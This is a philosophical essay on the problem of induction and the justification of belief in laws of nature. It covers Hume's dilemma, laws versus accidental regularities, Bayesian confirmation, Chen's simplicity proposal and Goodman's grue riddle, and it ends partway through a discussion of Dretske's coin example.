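# The rationality of induction, scientific explanation and belief in laws of nature

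## What evidence entails and what laws claim

A law of nature is a general principle about how things behave at all places and times. Standard examples are Newton's law of gravitation, Einstein's field equations and the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. Scientists believe in laws like these, or in close successors of them, and think they have good grounds for doing so. Yet people observe only particular things at particular places, and no finite list of such observations guarantees a principle about everything. Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what could justify belief in laws. This question is closely related to the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. It is harder than Hume's problem in one respect, because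 a law seems to be more than a pattern that never fails.

### Evidence and its logical closure

Suppose a laboratory has melted 1,000 samples of gold, and each melted at 1,064 °C. That record is the laboratory's evidence. More generally, the evidence (E) is everything that people have observed. One statement entails another when no possible situation makes the first true and the second false, and the logical closure of E is the set of all statements that E entails. In the gold case, the closure contains "sample 412 melted at 1,064 °C" and "at least 600 samples of gold have melted at 1,064 °C". It also contains "not all gold melts at 900 °C", which shows that a few observations can refute a generalisation outright.

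The closure contains nothing informative about sample 1,001. The statements in it that mention that sample, such as "sample 1,001 will melt at 1,064 °C or it will not", are true whatever the sample does. There is no contradiction in describing a world where the first thousand samples melt at 1,064 °C and the next one melts at 900 °C, though such a world would be very odd. The evidence therefore does not entail that the next sample will melt at 1,064 °C, and observing another million samples would not change that.

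Anyone who expects sample 1,001 to melt at 1,064 °C has therefore made an ampliative inference, one whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises entail. In one kind, enumerative induction, we infer from observed Fs that were G that the next F is G, or that all Fs are. In another, inference to the best explanation (IBE), we accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. A chemist uses IBE if she infers from a thousand identical results that gold atoms bind together in a fixed way, which would explain those results, and then expects sample 1,001 to melt at the same temperature because it consists of the same atoms. An inductive sceptic thinks that observations give us no reason for beliefs about the unobserved, whichever kind of inference we use.

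### From a true generalisation to a law

Belief in a law takes two steps beyond the evidence. One goes from the observed samples to the claim that all gold melts at 1,064 °C. The other goes from the truth of that generalisation to its being a law. It is natural to run the steps together, and a pair of examples that van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, traces to Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel pulls them apart:

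- No gold sphere is a mile wide.
- No uranium sphere is a mile wide.

It is probably true of the whole universe, past and future, that every gold sphere is less than a mile across, and that every uranium sphere is too. Van Fraassen specifies enriched uranium (uranium-235), which has a critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. A lump far smaller than a mile across would blow itself apart. Nothing comparable prevents a gold sphere of that size, though there may not be enough gold in one place to form one. So the uranium statement has a good claim to be a law, or at least a consequence of laws, while the gold statement is an accidental regularity.

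The two sentences don't differ in grammar, and attempts to find a formal mark of lawhood have had little success. In *Laws of Nature*, Hildebrand discusses a "naïve regularity theory" on which a law is any statement that is universal, true, contingent (it could have been false) and free of reference to particular people, places or times. The gold statement meets all four conditions without being a law. The conditions may also be too strict. Michael Tooley imagined a garden, owned by Smith, where all the fruit are apples. An orange turns into an elephant on the way in, an unseen force keeps pears out, and cherry trees bear apples or nothing. It would then seem to be a law that all the fruit in Smith's garden are apples, even though the statement refers to a particular person.

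A better-known test considers what would have happened in other circumstances. Nelson Goodman described a day when all the coins in his pocket were silver. It does not follow that a nickel would have been silver if he had put it there. But because silver melts at about 960 °C, it does follow that a piece of silver in a drawer would have melted if someone had heated it to that temperature. On the usual view, laws support such counterfactual conditionals and accidents do not. Van Fraassen argues that many ordinary counterfactuals depend on what the speaker tacitly holds fixed, so they cannot pick out an objective class of laws. The test still captures what people have in mind when they think that uranium *could not* form such a sphere.

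The logical relation between laws and truths is less contentious. If it is a law that A, then A is true, but A can be true without being a law. "It is a law that A" can therefore never be more probable than A itself. Van Fraassen draws a second consequence, which is more damaging for anyone who wants evidence of lawhood. The law claim fits the data only because A does, so conforming data cannot favour lawhood over mere truth. Any support the thousand samples give to "it is a law that gold melts at 1,064 °C", they also give to the bare generalisation. Something else must favour lawhood, and the traditional candidate is explanation, which van Fraassen thinks is why believers in laws rely so heavily on IBE.

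### Nomic realism and the generous reading of evidence

In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2023) uses the term "nomic realism" ("nomic" means "having to do with laws") for a position that many physicists and philosophers share. It combines two theses. The first, metaphysical realism, is that there is an objective, mind-independent fact about which propositions express laws. The second, epistemic realism, is that people can have justified beliefs about which propositions express the laws, given the evidence people will actually get.

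The difficulty lies in holding both that laws are objective and that people can be justified in believing in them. Either thesis alone raises little difficulty. If laws were human conventions, like the rules of chess, it would be easy to explain how people know them. If laws were objective but beyond justified belief, there would be no justified belief to explain. But if laws do not depend on human observers, it is unclear how observers can be justified in believing in them, since their only evidence does not entail the laws. Chen regards this as one case of a wider puzzle about how anyone can be justified in believing something that their evidence does not entail. The best-known reason to think the puzzle is deep is Hume's argument that any such justification either fails as a deduction or is circular.

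Chen lets E include every observation that anyone has made or ever will make, but even this much data would not close the gap. E would still cover only a tiny fraction of space and time. Nobody will ever count the particles in most regions of distant galaxies or measure the temperature of most of the gold in the universe. E is also coarse, since a reading of 1,064 °C is compatible with an enormous number of arrangements of the atoms in the sample. Philosophers call all the particular facts across space and time, observed and unobserved, the mosaic. Many different mosaics would yield the same E, and so would many different laws, including rivals that fit every observation equally well.

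A further problem is that even a list of every piece of gold there ever is, with its melting point, does not entail that all gold melts at 1,064 °C without the added premise that the list is complete. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, makes a similar point about an imaginary physicist whose evidence is the entire mosaic. She would still need to assume that the mosaic does not continue beyond what she has examined.

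### Humean and non-Humean laws

The size of the gap may depend on what laws are. On the Humean view (named after Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held it), the mosaic is fundamentally all there is. No necessary connections hold between distinct things, so what happens in one place never forces what happens in another, and laws are patterns in what happens. Since the absence of giant gold spheres is also a pattern, Humeans need a way to decide which patterns are laws. The most influential is David Lewis's best-system account. Truths about the world can be organised into axioms and their consequences in many ways, and the laws belong to the true system that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Taking every truth as an axiom would make a system as informative as possible but extremely complicated, while taking only "2 + 2 = 4" would make it simple but nearly empty. As the Stanford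 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains, the uranium statement plausibly gets in because it follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium. The gold statement would need its own axiom and would add almost no information.

Non-Humeans hold that something beyond the pattern of events makes the pattern hold. Hildebrand compares the world to a video game, where the regularities on the screen are there because a program imposes them. Non-Humeans disagree about what plays the program's part in nature. Some posit powers that belong to things, some posit a god, and some, including Chen, take laws themselves to be basic facts that constrain what can happen. David Armstrong proposed a relation of necessitation between properties. If being F necessitates being G, then whatever is F is G. Being uranium would then necessitate being less than a mile wide, while being gold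 would not. According to Hildebrand's *Non-Humean Theories of Natural Necessity*, the central attraction of all these theories is that they promise to explain why nature is regular. Lewis complained that Armstrong had only given his relation a suggestive name, without showing how it could force anything to be G.

Humeans and non-Humeans disagree about a universe containing only one particle, which moves at one metre per second for ever. The laws there may be Newton's, with the speed an accident that a collision would have changed. Or it may be a law that everything moves at one metre per second. Most non-Humeans count these as two possibilities with the same events, so even complete knowledge of the mosaic would not settle the laws. Humeans reply that there is only one possibility, described in two ways. This does not necessarily make laws easier to know, because, as Chen points out, Humean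 laws summarise the whole mosaic, and nobody has all of it.

### What it is to explain something

Whether explanation can support belief in laws depends partly on what an explanation is. The classic answer is the covering-law, or deductive-nomological, model, which Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from true premises, at least one of which is a law essential to the deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of an astronomer deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such a derivation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

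Accidental regularities do not explain their instances, even when the deduction is valid. If every member of the Greensbury school board in 1964 was bald, it follows that any given member was bald, but nobody would say that being on the board was the reason. The covering-law model excludes this case only because it requires a law among the premises, so it depends on a distinction between laws and accidents that Hempel admitted he could not supply. The model also accepts deductions that are not explanations. One can use optics to deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

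Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions needed to account for natural regularities. Salmon (1990) credits him with the first clear statement of this unification idea. Newton, for example, brought falling bodies and orbiting planets under one theory, and Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in terms of patterns of argument, holding that explanations are better when scientists can derive more conclusions from fewer patterns. He used this to argue that the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. People already explain the sizes of things by how they came about and what has happened to them since, so deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern and no new conclusions. Critics answer that Newtonian mechanics lets astronomers derive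 earlier positions of the planets from later ones just as economically as the reverse, although hardly anyone thinks that the future explains the past.

The unification idea is close to Lewis's best system, since on both accounts a theory is better when it covers more facts with fewer principles. But neither the unification idea nor the covering-law model shows that a hypothesis is more likely to be true because it would explain more, which would require a theory of how evidence bears on belief.

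### Bayes' theorem and a small calculation

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a hypothesis H as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior probability is the confidence before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is the confidence after it. By the rule of conditionalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out, a rational person who learns E and nothing else moves from P(H) to P(H | E), the prior probability of H on the supposition that E is true. Bayes' theorem gives its value:

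P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

Let H be "all gold melts at 1,064 °C", with a prior of 0.2, and let E be the result that one sample of gold, when heated, melts at that temperature. If H is true, the result is certain, so P(E | H) = 1. Suppose the chance of the result is 0.5 if H is false. The posterior is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, up from 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that evidence raises the probability of any hypothesis that entails it, provided that neither the hypothesis nor the evidence had a probability of 0 or 1 beforehand.

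H can be divided into two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 0.1: "all gold melts at 1,064 °C, and this is a law" and "all gold melts at 1,064 °C, but by accident". Each entails the result, so after one sample each has a probability of one sixth. If ten samples all melt at 1,064 °C, and the chance of each doing so is still 0.5 if H is false, the probability of H rises to about 0.996, with the law and the accident at about 0.498 each. The data make the generalisation almost certain but leave the law and the accident equally probable, which illustrates van Fraassen's point.

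A believer in laws will object to the equal priors. If nothing made gold melt at one temperature, the believer will argue, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for every piece in the universe to do so, and the prior probability of such an accident should have been far below 0.1. That may be right, but it means the believer favoured the law before any samples were tested, and needs a reason for this that does not come from the samples.

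## Hume's argument applied to laws

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked why someone who sees a flame expects heat. He gave a longer version of the argument in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) and applied it to every belief about things nobody has observed. He seldom used the word "induction". According to *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction*, readers saw him as a champion of inductive reasoning for about 150 years before he gained his present reputation as its great sceptic.

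### The dilemma

Hume starts from the claim that nobody can work out an effect just by examining its cause. Someone who had never seen a collision could study a moving billiard ball and find no reason to expect it to push a second ball forward, rather than stop dead or bounce back. We expect the second ball to move because we have seen many such collisions. But those collisions are all in the past, so to reach a conclusion about the next one, we have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, or as Hume puts it, that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity principle.

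Hume considers two kinds of argument for the uniformity principle. Demonstrative arguments use reasoning alone, as in mathematics, and nobody can deny their conclusions without contradiction. Probable arguments draw on experience. Hume thinks a demonstrative argument for the principle is impossible because we can conceive of nature changing course. For example, something might fall from the clouds that looked exactly like snow but tasted of salt or felt like fire. A probable argument would have to reason roughly that nature has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform. That inference is circular because it already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed.

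The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets the argument out as a series of premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

- Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
- Inferences from observed to unobserved cases presuppose the uniformity principle.
- Demonstrative arguments can only establish things whose denial is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in denying the uniformity principle.
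- Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle, and an argument may not presuppose its own conclusion.
- If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the observations to a conclusion about unobserved cases.
- An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is not justified.

If all of these are true, a thousand melted samples of gold do not justify any expectation about sample 1,001.

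Hume also observes that people become confident only after many similar experiences, even though the hundredth case is just like the first. He asks what reasoning could draw a conclusion from a hundred cases that it could not draw from one. Bayes' theorem gives a partial answer, since each further sample of gold that melts at 1,064 °C can make the generalisation more probable. But the calculation needs a prior and a figure for how likely each result would be if the generalisation were false, and Hume could ask what justifies those numbers.

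### Which premises commentators dispute

The uniformity principle has attracted the most complaints, because the future resembles the past only in some respects. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha also accuse Hume of a logical slip. Even if every inductive inference presupposes something about the world, they need not all presuppose the same thing, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. If each inference has its own presupposition, a probable argument for that presupposition need not be circular, but it will have its own presupposition, which needs another argument, and so on. Sober thinks this regress leaves Hume's sceptical conclusion much as it was, while Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle.

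Rejecting the uniformity principle does not resolve the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can ask, without mentioning the principle, what supports the inference from past loaves of bread to the next loaf. The next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction, and an argument from experience may still rely on the kind of inference in question.

Other critics think Hume underestimated what reasoning alone can do. Immanuel Kant held that it can establish some truths whose denial is not a contradiction, including truths about causation. A less ambitious proposal is to look for a demonstration that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us. Imagining a poisonous loaf shows us that such a loaf is possible, but it may still be extremely unlikely. James Van Cleve and David Papineau, among others, defend a kind of circularity. They think it is harmless to use an inductive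 rule to argue that the rule is reliable, provided that the conclusion is not among the premises.

Commentators disagree about whether Hume held the last premise, that an inference without a chain of reasoning behind it is not justified. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as a psychologist who asked what mechanism produces beliefs about the unobserved and concluded that it is custom, or habit, rather than reasoning. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, finds this reading hard to reconcile with the structure of the argument. Hume picks out a single step, the assumption that the unobserved resembles the observed, and looks for anything that could support it. This makes sense if he is asking what warrants the inference, since one unsupported step would undermine the whole. It makes much less sense if he only wants to know whether people reason in stages, because they might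 still do so elsewhere in the inference.

On Millican's reading, Hume showed that induction has no independent rational warrant, but rejected the idea that we should rely only on methods that have one. Hume himself relied on induction throughout his work on politics, history and religion, and wrote in the *Enquiry*, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point". Many later philosophers, however, have treated the missing warrant as a serious threat to science.

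### Putting a law in the conclusion

Most of Hume's argument still applies when the conclusion is "it is a law that gold melts at 1,064 °C". Denying that something is a law of nature involves no contradiction. Hume makes this point himself about the law of motion that the force of a moving body (its momentum, in modern terms) is proportional to its quantity of matter and its velocity. Geometry helps people apply this law when they design machines, but "the discovery of the law itself is owing merely to experience". Experience bears on what happens at unexamined places and times only if they resemble the examined ones. And since the law about gold entails that all gold melts at 1,064 °C, anyone with no reason to believe the generalisation has no reason to believe the law.

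A believer in laws may hope to infer a law first, from the observed samples, and then use the law to infer what the unobserved samples are like. Hume discusses an argument of this form in the *Treatise*, with powers in place of laws. Bread has nourished people in the past, so it must have a power to nourish, and because it has that power, it will nourish people in future. Hume grants for the sake of argument that the earlier loaves had such a power, but replies that experience shows at most that those loaves had it at those times. We still need a reason to think that other loaves with the same colour and texture have it too. If we answer that similar loaves have always turned out to have similar powers, we are again talking about observed loaves, and Hume can repeat his objection. In the *Enquiry* he calls the appeal to powers "the same difficulty, couched in different terms".

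Unlike a power, a law cannot lapse. A loaf could lose its power to nourish, but if some gold failed to melt at 1,064 °C tomorrow, there would never have been a law that all gold melts at that temperature. Once we know the law, we can therefore be certain about sample 1,001. But this also makes a law harder to establish than a power, because it is not enough to know that something made the first thousand samples melt as they did. We need a reason to think that they fell under a law about all gold, rather than a law about gold melted before today, or no law at all. The thousand results would be the same in each case.

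The argument changes in two respects when its conclusion is a law. First, the uniformity principle would not be enough even if we could prove it. If we knew that all unobserved gold resembles observed gold, we could conclude that every sample melts at 1,064 °C, which would answer Hume's question about gold. We could also conclude that no gold sphere anywhere is a mile wide, though that is true only by accident. Uniformity would justify both generalisations without showing which is a law.

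The other change favours people who believe in laws. Hume's probable arguments all extend a resemblance from some cases to others. Believers in laws often argue that a law would explain the regularity, and they take this to be a different kind of argument. If inference to the best explanation (IBE) really is independent of enumerative induction, the charge of circularity does not automatically apply to it, though it would still need its own justification.

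### Three readings of "nature is uniform"

The uniformity principle is vague. Chen distinguishes three readings of it for laws, according to whether the evidence, the mosaic or the law is supposed to be uniform, and rejects all three.

No two experiments are exactly the same, and neither are their results, so our evidence is not strictly uniform, if "uniform" means that the same experiment always gives the same result. Nor do physicists mainly look for sameness. The evidence for general relativity is stronger because it comes from many different sources, which let physicists check the theory in different ways. Uniform evidence would also be of limited use, since we could learn nothing from it about regions that nobody ever observes.

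The universe contains very different things in different places, so the mosaic is not uniform, although people often have this kind of uniformity in mind. Hydrogen fuses into helium in the core of the sun but not in a garden, and elsewhere stars collide and black holes merge. This variety doesn't make anyone doubt induction. Chen suggests that some of it may even be necessary for induction, because a completely uniform universe might lack the differences between past and future that we depend on when we learn from experience.

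Applying uniformity to the law looks more promising. One way is to require laws to have the form "for all x, if x is F, then x is G", but this excludes almost nothing, because almost any fact can be put in that form. If Chen has five coins in his pocket, then it is true of everything, everywhere and at all times, that Chen has five coins in his pocket. Another way is to forbid laws to mention particular things, places or times, but this is too strict. Some physicists and philosophers think there is a law, the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). They use it to explain why so many processes run in only one direction, such as ice melting in warm water. The proposal may be wrong, but we should not reject it just because it mentions a particular time.

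A third option is to say that the same law must apply everywhere and always. Chen's counterexample is a variant of Newton's second law, which relates the force F on a body to its mass m and acceleration a:

- F = ma, at all times up to and including t
- F = (8m⁹ − m⁵/7 + πm³ + km² + m)a, at all times after t

Here k is a constant, and F is the gravitational force given by Newton's theory. If k is zero and mass is measured in kilograms, any stone dropped near the Earth's surface before t accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. After t, a one-kilogram stone accelerates at about 0.8, and a two-kilogram stone at about 0.005. The uniformity principle was supposed to exclude sudden changes like this. But the two lines together make up one law that applies at every place and time, so the requirement excludes nothing. If t is later than every observation anyone will ever make, the law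 fits all our evidence as well as F = ma does.

Banning all change over time would not help. Chen gives another example, F = ma/(t + k), where t is now the time at which we apply the law. The relation between force and acceleration would then change constantly, but in an orderly way that physicists could discover. Chen concludes that induction needs reasonably simple laws, whether or not they stay the same over time. The law with the ninth power of m is a bad candidate because it is so complicated.

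I think Chen is right that "nature is uniform" is a poor statement of what we assume, though Hume's other wording, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, is easier to defend. One can add "in the relevant respects", but must then say which respects are relevant. Chen's proposal about simplicity could answer that, but it does not escape Hume's dilemma. We can suppose without contradiction that the laws are complicated, and if we argue that simple laws have served physicists well so far, we assume that they will go on doing so. Chen accepts that the preference for simple laws has no deeper justification and treats it as a basic principle of reasoning.

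### What an induction is about

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, objects that Chen has changed the subject. On Schwarz's reading, Chen takes the problem of induction to be justifying an inference from our evidence to the laws and the entire mosaic. Schwarz does not know anyone who thinks that inference is justified, given how little of the mosaic we observe. People normally want to justify more modest conclusions, which concern events and do not mention laws. The sun has risen every morning, so it will probably rise tomorrow. Several samples of gold have melted at about 1,064 °C, so other gold probably melts at about that temperature.

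The complaint about the entire mosaic is a little unfair. Chen says that we want to know the whole of physical reality, but when he states Hume's problem, he asks what justifies inferences to *other parts* of the mosaic, including those that future observations will reveal. Schwarz's point about laws is stronger. We can believe that the next sample will melt at 1,064 °C without any view about whether this is a law, and a philosopher who thinks there are no laws can believe it too. Belief in laws therefore needs a justification that ordinary prediction does not.

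Anyone who hopes to justify prediction by way of laws may need to assume more than that the laws are simple. Schwarz imagines a world whose laws are simple but leave some things out. They might not mention the properties on which melting points depend, and those properties might vary without any pattern. Someone could then know that the laws were simple and still have no idea how the next piece of gold would behave. Chen could reply that a physicist would prefer laws that cover melting points, since informativeness also counts in their favour. Schwarz would answer that even an informative system of laws can leave out some of what exists, so we also need to assume that the unobserved events themselves are orderly.

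### Does the sceptic have an argument?

So far the sceptic has mostly asked questions. Someone who believes that gold will go on melting at 1,064 °C cannot give an argument that the sceptic will accept, but it is not clear why that should make the belief irrational. Roger White calls this "the problem of the problem of induction". In *The Ineffability of Induction*, Builes compares the sceptic to a flat-earther. We may never persuade a flat-earther that the Earth is round, but that does not oblige us to stop believing it.

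The sceptic must do more than list ways in which the future might differ from the past. Builes imagines a mathematical sceptic who says that there are infinitely many possibilities in which 2 + 2 is not 4, and asks how we know that none of them is actual. We would deny that there are any such possibilities. It is harder to deny that gold could melt at 900 °C tomorrow, which is why scepticism about induction is more troubling. But everyone who makes ampliative inferences accepts that they might be wrong, so the sceptic has to show that the possibility of error leaves us with no good reason for our expectations.

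White, in *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015), thinks that many versions of the argument depend on assumptions that fail under scrutiny, and that the most disturbing version concerns reliability. This version uses a principle stated by Cariani in *Some Questions about the Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015), that if someone considers whether the methods behind a belief are reliable, and has no justification for thinking that they are, the belief is not justified. A chemist might predict the melting point of sample 1,001 and then wonder whether induction is reliable. The sceptic argues that she cannot establish its reliability by induction or in any other way. The principle then implies that she should give up her prediction.

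This is a proper argument, but one can question the principle. Van Cleve and others hold that a reliable method can justify beliefs even if the person using it cannot show that it is reliable. The principle also has an odd consequence. Because it applies only to people who think about reliability, a child who avoids a candle flame after one burn can be justified in expecting another burn, while a philosopher who has read Hume may not be.

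White leaves the principle unchanged and argues that, before using induction, we can have grounds for expecting it to be reliable. Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, explain his reasoning with strings of 0s and 1s, which might record whether the sun rises each day. Suppose a demon wants a string that will make an inductive reasoner go wrong. A string of only 0s won't work, because the reasoner will soon predict 0 every time and be right. A patternless string is not much better, because the reasoner will make no predictions. The demon has to set up patterns and then break them, without doing so in a regular way that the reasoner would notice. Strings that repeatedly mislead the reasoner therefore seem to be rare, while it is easy to find strings on which induction succeeds. White suggests that if every string is equally probable, induction is more likely to do well than badly.

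Barnett and Li show that this does not follow. They consider a rule called Fool Me Once, which predicts 0 until a 1 appears and then makes no more predictions. A correct prediction scores +1 and a mistake scores −1. No string can make this rule fail more than once, and a long run of 0s gives it a high score, so it seems to have the same advantage as induction. Here are its scores on all eight strings of length three:

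| Strings | Number of strings | Score on each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beginning with 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Beginning with 01 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | +1 |
| 000 | 1 | +3 |

The scores add up to zero because a few large successes balance many small failures, so the rule does no better on average than random guessing. The same is true of every rule, including induction, for strings of any length. However a string begins, there are exactly as many ways for it to continue with a 0 as with a 1. If all complete strings are equally probable, each prediction has a one-half probability of being right.

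So White's argument for the reliability of induction fails, at least in this simple case, but that doesn't make the sceptic right. If we treat all complete strings as equally probable, we have already assumed that the past is no guide to the future, as with a fair roulette wheel. Someone who thinks induction is rational will reject that assumption for sunrises and melting points. The sceptic must then argue that rationality requires the assumption, and the defender of induction must explain why some strings deserve a higher probability than others.

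### Persuading the sceptic and building a theory

A philosopher answering Hume might be trying to persuade the inductive sceptic, using only premises and methods the sceptic accepts. Alternatively, the philosopher might be trying to build a coherent theory on which induction is rational, which may use assumptions the sceptic rejects.

A sceptic who refuses every ampliative inference probably can't be persuaded to accept induction. But a similar problem arises for deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts that p, and that if p then q, but will not infer q. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept a further premise, that q follows from the other two, but it still won't draw the conclusion. If we can be rational in using deduction without an argument that would persuade the tortoise, then our inability to persuade an inductive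 sceptic is not enough to make induction irrational.

A theory of why induction is rational has a better chance of being coherent, but coherence is an easy standard to meet. Even a counter-inductivist, who expects the opposite of whatever has usually happened, can meet it. Her method has nearly always failed, and by her own rule this is a reason to expect it to succeed next time. She can therefore support her method by using it, just as we can support ours. Papineau accepts the parallel, and says that his inductive defence of induction is "not supposed to do very much". He uses it to check that our beliefs fit together, and does not offer it to people who reject induction. Wesley Salmon thought that this sort of modesty could go too far. He wrote that philosophers who simply postulate whatever induction needs are in effect "making scientific method a matter of faith".

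A worthwhile theory should therefore state its assumptions and give some reason to prefer them to the counter-inductivist's, even if that reason would not persuade her. To justify belief in laws as well as predictions, it must also give a reason to think that some regularities are laws.

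## Which generalisations are supported by their instances

Anyone who expects unobserved cases to resemble observed ones has to say in which respects they will be alike. In the 1940s and 1950s Nelson Goodman showed that this is hard, because observed cases always have countless features in common, and extending different features to new cases gives contradictory predictions. He called the problem of choosing which features to extend the new riddle of induction, and thought the answer had to do with the difference between laws and accidents.

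### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue", which he defined using an arbitrary time t. If t is the start of the year 2100, the definition is:

- Something is grue if people first examine it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a miner examines today is grue even if it stays green for ever. An emerald that lies unseen in the ground until 2101 is grue only if it is blue.

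Every emerald examined so far has been green. Since they were all examined before 2100, they have all been grue too. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2101. Nobody takes the grue hypothesis seriously, but it is difficult to say what is wrong with it.

Induction can't be purely formal, as some deductive rules are. A purely formal rule of induction would say that if all observed Fs have been G, the next F will probably be G, whatever F and G stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* shows why this fails, using an example of Goodman's from 1946. Someone draws a red marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE Day. Call a marble S if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All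 ninety-nine marbles are both red and S, so the rule predicts that marble 100 will be red and also that it will be S. But marble 100 is drawn after VE Day, so if it is S, it is not red.

Adding the dates to the evidence does not solve the problem. All ninety-nine marbles came out by VE Day and were red, so the rule would predict that marble 100 will also come out by VE Day, which we know is false. Banning words whose definitions refer to a time does not work either. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green, the reverse of "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "examined before 2100 and grue, or not examined before 2100 and bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition refers to a time.

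Becker (1977), in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, argued for Goodman's claim that, without some restriction on hypotheses, any data would support any prediction. The formal rule that instances support a generalisation can fail even when the hypothesis uses only ordinary words. Suppose three people are leaving a room, and the hypothesis is that everyone leaves with somebody else's hat. Ann leaves with Bob's hat and Bob with Ann's. Both are instances of the hypothesis, but together they refute it, because the only hat left for the third person is their own.

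Bayes' theorem does not solve the riddle by itself. Both emerald hypotheses entail the evidence, so even a million green emeralds would leave their relative probabilities unchanged, just as the melted gold samples did not change the relative probabilities of the law and the accident. Any preference for green must already be in the priors. In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober attributes this preference to other theories we hold, for example that emeralds share a physical structure and that structure determines colour. But these theories also cover unexamined emeralds, so our past observations do not establish them.

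### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman's own answer appeals to the history of our language. People have often used "green", but hardly ever "grue", to make predictions about new cases, so Goodman called "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence, he said, we should project the one with the better entrenched predicates, that is, extend it to new cases. A predicate is projectible if we may properly use it to make predictions about new cases.

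The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this comes very close to saying that the projectible predicates are the ones we do project. If people had spent centuries making predictions with "grue", then under Goodman's rule they should expect blue emeralds after 2100. Goodman might accept this, since he thought rules of induction are justified by fitting accepted practice. But how people have talked about emeralds doesn't seem to be evidence about what colour emeralds are.

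Other philosophers think the difference lies in the properties themselves. W. V. Quine connected projectibility with natural kinds in 1969, and David Lewis later distinguished natural properties, which make the things that share them genuinely similar, from artificial ones. Two green emeralds are alike in colour, but a green emerald and a blue one may both be grue. This view has an advantage over Goodman's answer because it allows that a whole community could be wrong to project "grue".

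However, we still have to find out which properties are natural, and looking at more emeralds won't help, since the ones we examine are all both green and grue. Even if we knew that green is natural, we would need a reason to think that unexamined emeralds share the natural properties of the examined ones, and Hume would ask where that reason comes from. Quine suggested that natural selection had favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led them to good predictions. But ancestors who expected emeralds to be grue would have made the same predictions about every emerald they met as those who expected them to be green, and would have survived just as well.

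### Copper and third sons

Goodman connected the riddle with laws by arguing that instances support lawlike generalisations, meaning those that would be laws if they were true, but not accidental ones. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect other pieces to do so, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the other men there to be third sons. "All emeralds are grue" would then get no support from its instances because it is not lawlike.

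Lange (1999), in *Why Are the Laws of Nature So Important to Science?*, finds versions of Goodman's view in John Stuart Mill, C. S. Peirce, Hans Reichenbach and P. F. Strawson, among others. Goodman, though, thought that we call a sentence a law because we use it to make predictions, rather than the other way round. If he was right, lawlikeness cannot explain why some predictions are reasonable, and entrenchment has to explain this instead.

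### Ten tosses of a coin

The claim that accidents get no support from their instances is ambiguous. Fred Dretske, in his *Laws of Nature* (1977), brings this out with a coin that we have tested and found to be fair. Someone is going to toss it ten times and conjectures that it will land heads every time. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, all equally probable, and only one is all heads. The probabilities change as follows if the coin keeps landing heads:

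| Heads so far | Probability that all ten land heads | Probability that the tenth lands heads |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

After nine heads, the conjecture that all ten tosses land heads is 512 times more probable than at the start. But the tenth toss is no more likely to land heads than before. The nine heads have eliminated 1,022 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and the two that remain differ only in the tenth toss. Ken Gemes calls this kind of support "mere content cutting". It makes a hypothesis more probable only by confirming that part of it is true, and provides no evidence about the rest.

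Support that reaches unobserved cases requires something more. As Sober explains, the observations E make the next case more likely to be G only if the two are positively correlated:

P(next is G and E) > P(next is G) × P(E)

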